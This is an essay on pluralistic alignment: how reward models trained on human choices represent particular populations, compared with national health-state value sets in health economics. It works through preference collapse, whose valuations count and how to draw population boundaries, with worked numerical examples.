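# Representing population-specific preferences in learned reward models

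## Reward models, value sets and what it means to represent a population

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a reply and predicts, as a number, how much people would like the reply. AI developers train reward models on people's choices between replies, then use the scores to shape how chatbots behave. The scores therefore depend on whose choices were used in training. Research on how AI systems should handle disagreement between people is called pluralistic alignment, and most of it is only a few years old. Health economists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because they need numbers for how bad a country's public considers an illness to be.

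*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives an invented example in which two groups use the same chatbot and a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One group prefers a reply that affirms their faith, while the other prefers a secular reply about healing taking time. A reward model gives each reply a single score, so it can rank the religious reply higher, rank the secular one higher, or score them about equally, which describes neither group. To represent both groups better, developers have to add the group as an input or train a separate model for each group.

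### From choices to scores

Reward models are mostly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. They then show people pairs of replies, record which one each person picks, and train the reward model to predict those picks. Finally, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model from the first step, with one small added layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the reply into a score.

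When ChatGPT came out, RLHF got most of the attention given to post-training. It is now used alongside newer methods, notably reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert says that preference training now mostly contributes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and one would expect populations to differ on these. Some methods train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but they still need pairs that reflect somebody's preferences.

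The link between a choice and a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to prompt x. The probability that a person picks y₁ over y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

If the religious reply scores 1.4 and the secular one 0.6, their exponentials are 4.06 and 1.82. The probability that a person picks the religious reply is then 4.06 / (4.06 + 1.82), or 0.69.

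Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the reply the person picked. Here it is 0.37 if the person picked the religious reply and 1.17 if they picked the secular one. If a hundred people judge the same pair, the total penalty is smallest when the predicted probability of each reply equals the share of people who picked it. So if 69 of the hundred pick the religious reply, a reward model learns a gap of roughly 0.8.

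If both groups contribute equal numbers of comparisons, and 80% of one and 30% of the other prefer the religious reply, the pooled share is 55%, which gives a reward gap of about 0.2. (With unequal numbers, the average would tilt towards the group that supplied more comparisons.) The last step of RLHF then amplifies this slight majority. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point, with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal model under this penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. If β is 0.05 and the starting model wrote both replies equally often, a gap of 0.2 becomes odds of about 55 to 1. The model then gives the religious reply about 98% of the time, even to the group in which 70% prefer the other. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues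 (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call this amplification of a majority "preference collapse".

The procedure also rests on assumptions about the people making the choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three: each person has a preference about the reply, the task captures that preference, and averaging over people who disagree recovers the true signal. Pluralistic alignment began by challenging the third, since disagreement may reflect real differences in values. The first two get less attention, though some recorded choices may come from people who had no preference until they were asked.

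Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so scores of 11.4 and 10.6 give the same 0.69 as before. Because respondents compare replies to the same prompt, a reward model can add one constant to all its scores for the grief prompt and a different constant to those for a tax question without changing any predicted choice. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six open reward models score four replies to each of 378 prompts and kept the best-scoring 30% of all the replies. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of some separately generated replies. Every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, yet human raters' average helpfulness score for the selected replies fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Raw score levels therefore seem to carry some information in practice, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't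 guarantee it. When two populations each have their own reward model, a higher raw score in one model is no evidence that its population likes the reply more, so the comparison should use predicted choice probabilities.

### An older tool of the same kind

A health service with a limited budget has to compare different kinds of treatment, such as one that relieves pain and one that helps people walk. To do this, health economists describe health with a short questionnaire. A widely used one, the EQ-5D-5L, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, with five levels of severity for each. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states, which is too many to ask about, so researchers interview a sample of a country's public about a small selection. In some tasks, such as the time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up to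 avoid a state. In others, they choose between two states. The researchers then fit a statistical model to the answers and publish a value for every state.

The result is a value set, which is a table or formula, usually national, that gives full health the value 1 and being dead the value 0. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative values. Multiplying the value of a state by the years a person spends in it gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs, and a treatment that raises the value to 0.8 for those ten years adds one QALY.

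Value sets and reward models are both functions fitted to choices from a sample, and both score things that nobody in the sample saw. Unlike a reward model trained only on comparisons, a value set has two fixed points, 1 and 0, so a gain of 0.1 counts the same whichever states it lies between, and it makes sense to multiply that gain by years.

A value set is also usually named for a country, while most reward models name no population, but that doesn't make them neutral. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models opinion questions from American surveys, with each possible answer as a reply. Elle converted the scores into shares by extending the exponential formula from two options to all of them, then compared the shares with the real answers of 60 demographic groups. The models fitted some groups better than others, and the order of the groups was fairly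 similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best fit was to people from the American South and people with less formal education. How close the fit was in absolute terms depended mostly on the model. Part of that may be an artefact, since doubling all of a model's scores makes the shares more extreme without changing its rankings. The seven models also date from 2023, and newer ones may fit different groups best. Even so, a reward model with no named population still represents one in effect, and its developers may not know which.

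### The target

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the target as P(y | x, g), the probability that a person in reference group g gives answer y to question x. A reward model learns from choices between replies, so the corresponding target is the share of people in g who prefer one reply to another.

Surveys show what such a target can look like. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports on polls in 25 countries that asked whether gambling is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. In Indonesia, 89% of adults called it unacceptable. In Australia, 33% called it unacceptable, 25% called it acceptable and 43% said it was not a moral issue (figures are rounded). A single answer could summarize the Indonesian distribution with little loss. Australia has no majority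 view, so a model that always answered "not a moral issue" for Australians would misstate the opinion of more than half of them.

These figures are estimates from samples, so the target has a margin of error. They are also answers to a survey question, and it is unclear how an attitude to gambling translates into a preference between two chatbot replies about poker odds, for example. Someone who thinks poker is wrong might still want the odds explained plainly. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work and ran their own survey to address it. They recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60 and chose among four replies to each, three of which the researchers had picked to differ in values, such as traditional versus secular. People within each country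 differed widely in what they chose. The value dimensions explained little of the difference between countries, at least on everyday prompts like these. The two groups in the example about loss may well live in the same country.

### Covering views, following one, matching shares

Even after the population is settled, "representing" it can mean different things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with a made-up question about whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change.

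A system might set out all three positions in its reply. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political science term for the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. It suits advice, but it doesn't show how many people hold each position. It is also hard to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, because a generous rule gives fringe views the same weight as common ones.

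Under steerable pluralism, the system instead takes a perspective as an instruction and sticks to it. In the streets example, the instruction is to put access for people with limited mobility first, and a good reply works out coherently what follows from that. The instruction can also name a group of people, such as residents with limited mobility. This is difficult because those residents may disagree among themselves about car-free streets, and a system with no data on their views will tend to fall back on a stereotype.

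Distributional pluralism means that a system gives each answer in proportion to the share of the population that holds it. Over many runs, the system should favor broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 30% and the status quo 20%. This is useful for simulating a survey. It is less attractive in a product, because the system would also express harmful opinions in proportion to their share, and for many open-ended questions nobody has measured the shares.

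A system can do well on one of these aims and badly on another. One that always argued for broad expansion would follow the most common view faithfully but get the shares wrong. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found 29 that stated both an aim and a measured human population clearly enough to classify. Some counted under more than one heading, giving 38 entries: 18 for matching shares, 16 for following a perspective and 4 for covering the range of views.

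A reward model for a named population mainly serves the aim of steering. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) describe their aim that way in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, where they train separate models for seven countries. But the instruction "follow Australia" is incomplete when Australians split 33, 25 and 43, because someone must still decide whether the model should reproduce the split or match the largest group. Halpern and colleagues propose to keep the split by training several reward functions, weighted so that the share of functions preferring a reply matches the share of people who do. Each function gets its own language model. A developer can then show users the replies from all the models, let each user pick the one that fits, or draw one at random in proportion to its weight. These options roughly correspond to the three aims, so the developer can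 choose between the aims once the system is in use, provided that the training has preserved the disagreement.

### A population is not a user

Personalisation, which fits a system to one person, uses much the same data and methods as fitting one to a population, and researchers disagree on how to classify it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as steerable pluralism, because the system adopts the values of a particular user. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, and Oh and colleagues also call per-user and per-population alignment distinct objectives.

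Separating population modeling from individual prediction seems right when deciding what counts as success. A model could match the Australian gambling figures exactly and still be a poor personal assistant. If it knew nothing else about an individual Australian, its best guess would be "not a moral issue", which would be wrong 57% of the time. A system could also predict every one of its users correctly without representing Australian views, if those users were mostly young men in Sydney. Accurate individual predictions describe a population only when the individuals are a fair sample of it, or when somebody reweights them to look like one.

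Before training a reward model for a named population, someone has to decide whose valuations count and where the population's boundary lies. Health economics has a well-developed method for measuring a country's valuations, and long experience in judging when a country needs its own value set and when it can use a neighbour's. The developer of a reward model must then collect comparisons from the right people, train on them, and separate the preferences particular to those people from those that nearly everyone shares. A developer who serves several populations with one system also needs a rule for combining their preferences. The model must be tested before anyone can say what can be claimed about it, because a good overall match can hide large errors about particular groups.

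## Choosing whose valuations count

Anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's values first has to say who belongs to society. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the problem into three decisions: whose values to include (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because any procedure for making them already needs a group of people to start from. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

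Baum's main example is a self-driving car. Its passengers want to arrive quickly, while almost everyone else would be better off if the car saved energy. One study found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how such cars were programmed. A car that learns its driving style from its passengers counts only their preferences, whether or not its designers saw this as a choice.

After deciding who has standing, a developer must also choose the role in which people answer, for instance as a customer choosing for herself or as a citizen choosing for everyone. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while one that followed her view of how she ought to drive would save energy, and either could be said to reflect her real view.

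The people who answer valuation questions need not be the ones who decide whose answers count. Britain's new value set for the EQ-5D-5L health questionnaire uses valuations from members of the public. According to the *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a steering group of academics, health officials and the foundation behind the questionnaire oversaw the study, and patients helped to shape its design. NICE, which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service, was also on the steering group.

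### The public's values or the patients'

Most health agencies that use QALYs take their values from the general public, who mostly have to imagine the illnesses they are valuing. NICE and its Dutch counterpart require the public's values, while Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers values from people living in the health state. The choice affects which treatments get funded, because patients usually rate their own condition higher than the public rates a description of it. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 articles on the question and sorted their arguments into 16 for using patients' values and 19 for using the public's.

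Much of the case for using the public's valuations is about money and fairness. Taxpayers and people who pay insurance premiums fund the care, so they should have a say in what counts as a benefit. They also pay before they know what will happen to them, which suggests using the preferences they hold at that point. A related argument comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that principles are fair if people would choose them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. A healthy person who doesn't know which illness they will get is partly behind the veil, whereas a patient has a stake in one disease. In 1996, an influential American panel on cost-effectiveness used this argument to recommend using the public's values.

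In a doctoral thesis chapter written with Werner Brouwer, Versteegh finds these arguments weaker than they look. The veil of ignorance hides little, since healthy people know they are healthy, and 21.1% of the Dutch sample that valued EQ-5D states described their own health as fair or poor. People who really were behind the veil, or who were buying insurance, might well ask for the values of those who know what each illness is like.

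Helgesson and colleagues object that the argument from payment bears on who should control the budget, but gives no reason to think that taxpayers know how bad an illness is. They also doubt that patients exaggerate to get treatment. Patients tend to rate their own states higher than the public does, which makes a cure look less valuable and would weaken their case for treatment.

The case for using patients' valuations is that patients know more about what living with an illness is like. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, distinguish experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels to live through, from decision utility, which is how much people want it. They argue that measuring what people want is unlikely to reveal much about what the experience is like. Healthy people who imagine an illness tend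 to think about the shock of falling ill and overlook the parts of life it doesn't affect. They also underestimate how far people adapt.

Adaptation to illness or disability can hide real losses. Some adaptation is good, as when a paraplegic former cyclist takes up a wheelchair sport, or when people get better at using the abilities they still have. But patients may also lower their expectations, deny how ill they are, or forget what full health was like. Writers on the subject compare this to a "happy slave", who prefers slavery to freedom and is still harmed by it. If health includes what a person can do as well as how life feels, outsiders can notice losses that the patient has stopped noticing. Helgesson and colleagues accept this but still conclude, tentatively, that people with experience of a health state judge it more accurately, mainly because they are better informed. That seems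 right as far as accuracy goes, although patients who compare their own state with full health may also have to imagine one of the two.

Using the public's valuations favors patients who could be cured, while using patients' own valuations favors those who could only live longer, as Versteegh shows with an example. Suppose the public values a health state at 0.4 and the patients in it value it at 0.6. A complete cure would gain 0.6 QALYs a year on the public's values and 0.4 on the patients'. Ten more years in the same state would gain 4 QALYs on the public's values and 6 on the patients'.

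One option is to tell the public more about life with an illness, including how people adapt, before asking them to value it. Brazier, Akehurst and colleagues (2005), in *Should patients have a greater role in valuing health states?*, see a case for this. Versteegh and Brouwer (2016), in *Patient and general public preferences for health states*, suggest that guidelines could require QALYs calculated from both patient and public values. The thesis chapter gives a reason for keeping the two sets of values separate. Suppose the public values two illnesses equally, at 0.5, but patients value the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.8. People adapt less well to the first illness, which gives a health service with money for only one treatment a reason to treat it, and a single blended value would hide that reason.

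Brazier, Rowen and Karimi (2018) point out in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation for a health state classification system* that the dispute also conflates two choices, whose values to use and what those people should value. In Sweden, Germany and China, researchers have built value sets by asking large samples of the general public to value their own current health, good or bad. The equivalent for a reward model would be to ask a cross-section of a population to judge replies to their own questions. Many preference studies supply the prompts instead, so a respondent who has never lost anyone may have to judge how a chatbot should answer a grieving user. That respondent is in the same position as a healthy person valuing an illness.

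### For oneself or for everyone

The same person can also answer differently depending on whether the question is about their own life or about policy. The tasks behind a value set, such as the time trade-off, ask people about their own lives, while other studies ask how a health service should set its priorities. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organization OHE, explains that British policy on treatments for people near the end of life now draws on both kinds of answer, and that the two conflict.

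NICE replaced its special criteria for end-of-life treatments with a severity modifier, which multiplies the QALYs a treatment gains by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition takes away enough of the health a person could otherwise expect. This lowered the relative priority of end-of-life treatments, and the justification was what the public wants from the health service. In April 2026 NICE proposed to adopt the new value set, which is based on what members of the public want for themselves. This value set seems likely to make life-extending treatments near the end of life look better again.

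On average, the new value set gives higher values to states of ill health than the old one, which dates from the 1990s, so extra years lived in ill health count for more and improvements in health count for less. NICE reports that, in a sample of 39 past decisions, the new value set would have reduced the cost per QALY gained by a median of 12% for cancer medicines and raised it by a median of 59% for medicines that treat other conditions without lengthening life.

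According to OHE, when researchers ask how the health service should treat people at the end of life, many respondents would put better quality of life ahead of longer life. A person can want every extra month for themselves and still think that a public service should spend its money differently.

The same ambiguity affects reward models. Someone might pick the flattering reply to their own business plan and still not want a chatbot that flatters everyone. Asking raters which reply they would rather receive is sensible for tone or length. For replies that affect other people, or that could mislead the person asking, it makes more sense to ask which reply the chatbot should give to anyone who sends that message. If raters are just told to "pick the better reply", some will probably answer the first question and some the second, and nobody will be able to separate the answers afterwards.

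### Candidates for a reward model

Users have the strongest claim to know whether a reply helped them, just as patients do to know how their illness feels. They are also the group most likely to ignore a reply's effects on everyone else. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon taught it to be obscene.

An AI system may also partly shape its users' preferences. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated a population in which each person has an assistant that follows a model of that person's past values and pulls them back towards it. Strong, unchanging alignment of this kind made people slower to adjust when conditions changed. The simulation assumes this pull, but the paper cites some support for it, a randomized experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's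 own views on policy. A developer who keeps retraining on users' choices could therefore end up measuring the effect of the system's previous version.

A wider group is everyone the outputs affect, including a tenant who receives an eviction letter that a landlord wrote with a chatbot. The usual argument for including them is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. But it's unclear who belongs to this group, which political theorists call the boundary problem in democracy. Many of its members also can't easily take part. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that leaving them out could bias the result, for example because young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Future generations can't answer, so living people would have to guess their preferences.

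Citizens of the country where the system operates are much easier to list and sample. They also share laws and institutions, which gives some basis for treating them as a group that makes decisions together. But an accurate picture of the majority can still be bad for a minority. In *Modular update* (2026), its equality assessment of the new value set, NICE accepts that the change is likely to have a disproportionate adverse impact on some disabled people, because treatments that improve their lives without lengthening them will look less cost-effective. The affected conditions include migraine, plaque psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. NICE defends the change by arguing that the new values reflect what the public cares about today, and it plans to brief its committees on the groups that may lose out.

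Hardly anyone would say that hired respondents have a special right to decide. Developers use them because they are available, can learn a task and can produce many comparisons. If they answer as themselves, the reward model represents whoever takes that sort of work. If they instead follow the developer's written guidelines, it mostly represents those guidelines, plus their mistakes in applying them. Hiring is therefore better seen as a way to reach a population than as a way to decide whose preferences should count. A developer who wants hired respondents to answer as members of a named population has to recruit them from it.

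Domain experts can spot errors that others miss. A pharmacist will notice a dangerous dose in a reply that most readers would find clear and friendly. This is a good reason to let experts overrule popular taste on matters of fact, but much less reason to let them do so on matters of value. The pharmacist has no special authority on how many side effects are worth tolerating for a longer life. Expertise in ethics doesn't obviously help either. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully to the view that it is wrong to have children, which most people would not want an AI system to act on.

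That leaves the developer, who can at least write a consistent set of rules and take responsibility for them. But Baum cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI system's programmers have no special right to a bigger say than anyone else. AI developers are also disproportionately men from certain backgrounds. Still, a developer can't withdraw completely, because choosing any other group is itself a decision about values.

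A general-purpose reward model probably has to combine valuations from different groups, with experts judging facts and a broader sample judging the rest. If a model is named for a population, such as Brazilians, members of that population have to supply the valuations, and the label should also state whether they answered for themselves or for the population as a whole. Where users and the wider public disagree, a developer could publish scores for both, as Versteegh and Brouwer suggest for QALYs.

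### Local values and universal ones

Training a model on one country's valuations assumes that the country is entitled to have its own valuations. Gabriel (2020) treats this as a serious possibility in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Argument is unlikely to resolve people's moral disagreements, so building a single moral doctrine into AI would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Aligning a system with the principles of justice that its own society endorses largely avoids this. Americans already do something similar when they criticize parole algorithms for departing from the standard of fairness in their criminal justice system.

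Gabriel nevertheless thinks local principles are not enough. Some societies widely support oppressive practices, and governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to use AI however they like there. Even decent societies come into conflict because they disagree about what is right. Advanced AI may also resemble the internet, whose basic design carries across borders despite governments' efforts to localize it.

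Gabriel's main candidate for a shared standard is human rights, which people can support for different reasons. African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. However, the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence against a person. Rights to goods and services would give more guidance on what an AI system should do, but fewer people agree on them. Agreement can also be shallow. A review of 84 AI ethics codes found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they mean. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in them.

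For reward models, the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A rule against helping to persecute a minority can apply everywhere and exclude some replies. It doesn't settle whether a grieving user should get a religious reply or a secular one, because both respect human rights. Local valuations are most useful for choices like this, which make up a large part of what people ask chatbots to do. The hard cases fall in between, such as questions about divorce or blasphemy, where the majority in one country may regard a reply as ordinary advice and the majority in another may regard it as a violation of someone's rights.

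### Preferences that should not count

Some preferences seem to be bad targets no matter who holds them. Gabriel says that people want things that harm them, because of addiction or because they don't know the consequences. They also have preferences about other people's private lives, and sometimes they want others to suffer. Because of adaptation, people who have had little all their lives may ask for little. Imagining what each person would want if they were rational and well informed doesn't help much, because a well-informed person can still be cruel.

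A developer may want to exclude some people's valuations, but someone has to decide whose. Baum considers excluding "antisocial" people, as some democracies take the vote away from convicted criminals. This requires a definition of antisocial, and past societies have drawn the line between sanity and madness in ways that now look wrong. A developer who turned to the public to avoid imposing values would still impose them by choosing whom to ignore.

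This is a good objection to filters that nobody can see or challenge, but a weaker one to filters in general, because including every preference is also a choice, and Tay showed that it can end badly. Gabriel suggests looking for limits that people with different moral outlooks already accept, or asking what principles they would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. People could also set the limits by voting and public discussion. The veil is the hardest of these to use in practice, since the developer usually has to imagine what everyone else would choose. A vote is easier to check, but someone has to decide who can vote, which raises the question of standing again.

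Removing a respondent because some of their views are offensive also discards their views on poetry and tax advice, so it is usually better to remove particular comparisons. Another option is to leave the valuations alone and apply limits afterwards, which is roughly what NICE does. The value set records what the public said, and committees then add weight for severe conditions and take account of inequalities, so anyone can see which part came from the public and which from the committee.

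Training against a reward model amplifies whatever scores well, so later limits have more to counteract. If a population slightly prefers replies that mock some minority, the scores will push the language model towards mockery, and a separate rule will have to prevent it. Removing those comparisons before training is probably safer. The developer can still keep the unfiltered data, train a second reward model on it for comparison only, and publish how much the filter changed the scores.

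## Drawing the boundary of a population

A developer who wants a reward model for "the British" has to decide whom to recruit, and citizenship, residence, language and health service each define a different group. Citizens include pensioners living in Spain, while residents include Polish nurses in Leeds. English speakers include most of those residents and hundreds of millions of people elsewhere. Recruiting by health service would split the population into four, because England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each run their own.

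In health economics, *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) sampled adults living at private addresses in England to produce the country's value set. It selected 2,220 addresses at random and one person aged 18 or over at each, regardless of nationality, and obtained usable valuations from 996 people. The address list left out prisons and care homes, so the "English public" that valued severe illness excluded many people who live with it.

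The newer value set covers the whole United Kingdom. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) sets out the study plan, which divided 1,200 interviews in proportion to population: 1,010 in England, 100 in Scotland, 57 in Wales and 33 in Northern Ireland. The agencies that assess treatments in the four nations had not asked for extra respondents from the smaller nations. Interviews were in English, or in Welsh on request, so members of the UK public who spoke only another language, such as Urdu, could not take part.

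The choice of value set changes the reported averages. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) used both the UK and England value sets to score how 7,169 adults in England had described their own health in a 2017 survey. The average was 0.891 on the UK set and 0.885 on the England set. Among people who called their health very bad, it was 0.243 on the UK set and 0.313 on the England set.

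Most of that last gap probably has nothing to do with where the boundary lies. English respondents were to make up 84% of the UK sample. For the other 16% to pull the average down by 0.07 on their own, they would have had to value those states about 0.44 lower than the English did. The two studies also used different tasks and statistical models, about ten years apart. (NICE never adopted the England set, because of doubts about its data and modeling, and has required the UK set since 27 August 2026.)

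Such averages also involve two populations, the people whose health is scored and the people whose valuations determine the scores. In *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland* (2026), Cheng and Li report an average for Scottish adults of 0.827 using the UK value set and 0.819 using the England one. Neither average depends much on how Scots themselves value health states, because the England study interviewed nobody in Scotland and only one in twelve respondents in the UK study was Scottish. If Scots valued some health state 0.1 lower than everyone else, its UK value would fall by only 0.008.

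### Who decides who belongs

As Frederick Whelan explained in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983), a population can't decide who belongs to it by voting, because it would first have to decide who can vote.

Two British referendums show how the boundary of a population is drawn in practice. In 2014, residents of Scotland aged 16 or over could vote on Scottish independence, including citizens of other EU countries, but Scots living in London could not. In 2016, most EU citizens living in Britain and everyone under 18 could not vote on leaving the EU, but British citizens who had moved abroad within the previous 15 years could. Each time, an existing parliament decided who could vote, and no referendum had decided who could elect that parliament.

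One principled answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defends this principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) and shows that on most questions it would include nearly the whole world. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who is in the group. Avoiding this circularity requires including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. That may be the right answer for a chatbot sold in a hundred countries, but it doesn't help someone build a reward model for Britain. A weaker remedy is to keep the group small and limit what it may decide about outsiders.

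The other common answer defines the population by jurisdiction, so that people who live under the same laws or institutions decide together. Unlike the set of people affected, this group stays the same from one question to the next. But borders mostly come from wars, treaties and inheritance, so the principle assumes the boundary it was meant to justify. It excludes outsiders, however badly a decision affects them. It also leaves unclear whether to count children, prisoners and tourists, who all live under a country's laws. Even NICE doesn't follow it strictly. Its decisions are mainly for the health service in England, but it uses valuations from people in all four UK nations.

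For a reward model, jurisdiction seems the better place to start, because it defines a group that someone can sample. The developer can then ask who outside that group the system will affect most, and either add them or limit what the model decides about them. This doesn't solve Whelan's problem, since the developer is still choosing, but people who were left out can at least see the decision and object to it.

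### How much a boundary tells you

A boundary can be legitimate and still be a weak predictor of what people prefer. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 60% of people in country A prefer reply X to reply Y, while 40% in country B do. The countries look like natural units for two separate reward models because their majorities disagree, but 40% of people in each country don't share their own majority's preference.

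Scoring each person 1 if they prefer X and 0 if they don't shows how much of the variance country explains. The average over both countries is 0.5, and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01. The rest, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, is within the countries. Country therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4% of the variance. For it to explain half, the countries would have to split roughly 85 to 15 in opposite directions.

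A 4% share of variance helps very little in guessing what one person wants. Someone who knows a person's country will guess right 60% of the time, against 50% without it. But a difference that small can matter a great deal in setting a chatbot's behavior for each country, because training amplifies slight majorities, as it did with the two replies about loss. At the same settings as in that example, a 60% majority (a score gap of about 0.4) becomes odds of more than 3,000 to 1 for X in country A, and the same odds for Y in country B. Nearly all of that contrast comes from training rather than from differences between the two populations. A low share of variance is thus a reason to distrust any reward model that shows two populations as opposites, but it doesn't prove that their averages are the same.

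Research on values mostly finds modest differences between countries and large ones within them. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz, in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), compared surveys from dozens of countries and found that the countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman pooled 558 studies of cultural values and estimated that about 80% of the variation was within countries. They suggest it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of nations. The chatbot preferences that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries also varied widely within each one.

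Smaller groups don't necessarily do better. Schneider, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, built a separate value set for each of 874 people from an online survey that asked how bad slight, moderate and severe problems are, how much each of the five dimensions matters, and which states are as bad as being dead. They then measured the distance between each pair of people's value sets across all 3,125 health states, and calculated how much of that distance lay between groups.

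Age explained 2.6%, having children 1.7%, and the importance of religion 1.2%. Income and education each explained 0.9%, which could be due to chance, and sex explained 0.1%. All the characteristics together, including people's experience of illness, explained 7.8%.

Even that figure overstates how much the groups explain. The combined analysis used 41 separate group distinctions, and 41 random ones would explain about 4.7% of the variation among 874 people, which leaves roughly 3% after the usual correction. Random error in the personal value sets has the opposite effect, because it counts as variation within groups. Those sets predicted only 78% of the choices that people made in a separate check. The sample was also younger and better educated than the country. The true share could be somewhat higher than 3%, but it is unlikely to be large.

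A sample can match the census on every quota and still be unrepresentative on a characteristic that affects people's preferences. In a Jordanian study, *Factors associated with health state valuations*, Al Rabayah, Al Sayah and colleagues (2026) analyzed time trade-off interviews with 301 adults. The survey had quotas for region, age and gender, but none of these was clearly linked to people's valuations. Employment status had no quota, yet unemployed people valued health states 0.11 lower than employed people, other things being equal. People with more than one chronic illness gave values 0.12 lower than people with none, though that result comes from only 34 people and is barely statistically significant. With 301 respondents, the study could easily have missed modest effects of age or region.

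### Boundaries found in the data

Researchers can group people or countries by their preferences instead of by borders. *In varietate concordia* (Pinheiro, Feldens and colleagues, 2024) grouped 13 European Union countries by their EQ-5D-5L value sets. The researchers described each value set with 25 numbers, which give the value a person loses at each of the five levels on each of the five dimensions. A program started with each country as its own cluster and repeatedly merged the clusters whose numbers were closest, until only one was left. The researchers then chose the number of clusters beyond which adding more explained little more of the variation.

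That gave five clusters. The largest contained Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany, and another contained Hungary, Italy and Portugal. The other three paired Poland with Romania, France with Spain, and Denmark with Ireland. Several of these clusters don't follow geography or language. Hungary is far from Portugal, and Denmark was grouped with Ireland rather than Sweden because the Danes and the Irish gave extreme anxiety or depression more weight than extreme pain.

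The 25 numbers are estimates from samples of roughly 800 to 1,500 people, so Pinheiro and colleagues repeated the exercise with simulated values that varied as much as the standard errors allowed. Romania joined the cluster of Hungary, Italy and Portugal, leaving Poland in a cluster by itself. The clusters also became less distinct. The Dunn index, which divides the smallest distance between clusters by the largest distance within one, fell from 0.78 to 0.59. Among only the 11 countries that had used the newer interview protocol, it fell from 0.83 to 0.22. Some fall was inevitable because simulated values scatter, but even the original 0.78 is below 1, which means that some countries in different clusters were closer than the two least similar countries within a cluster.

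Three of the clusters kept their core members throughout, so the exercise did find some stable groups. The pairing of France and Spain is the least convincing. On average, their value sets showed no further loss between severe and extreme problems, and Pinheiro and colleagues accept that this may come from how the original studies derived the values. That seems more likely than people in both countries considering extreme problems no worse than severe ones.

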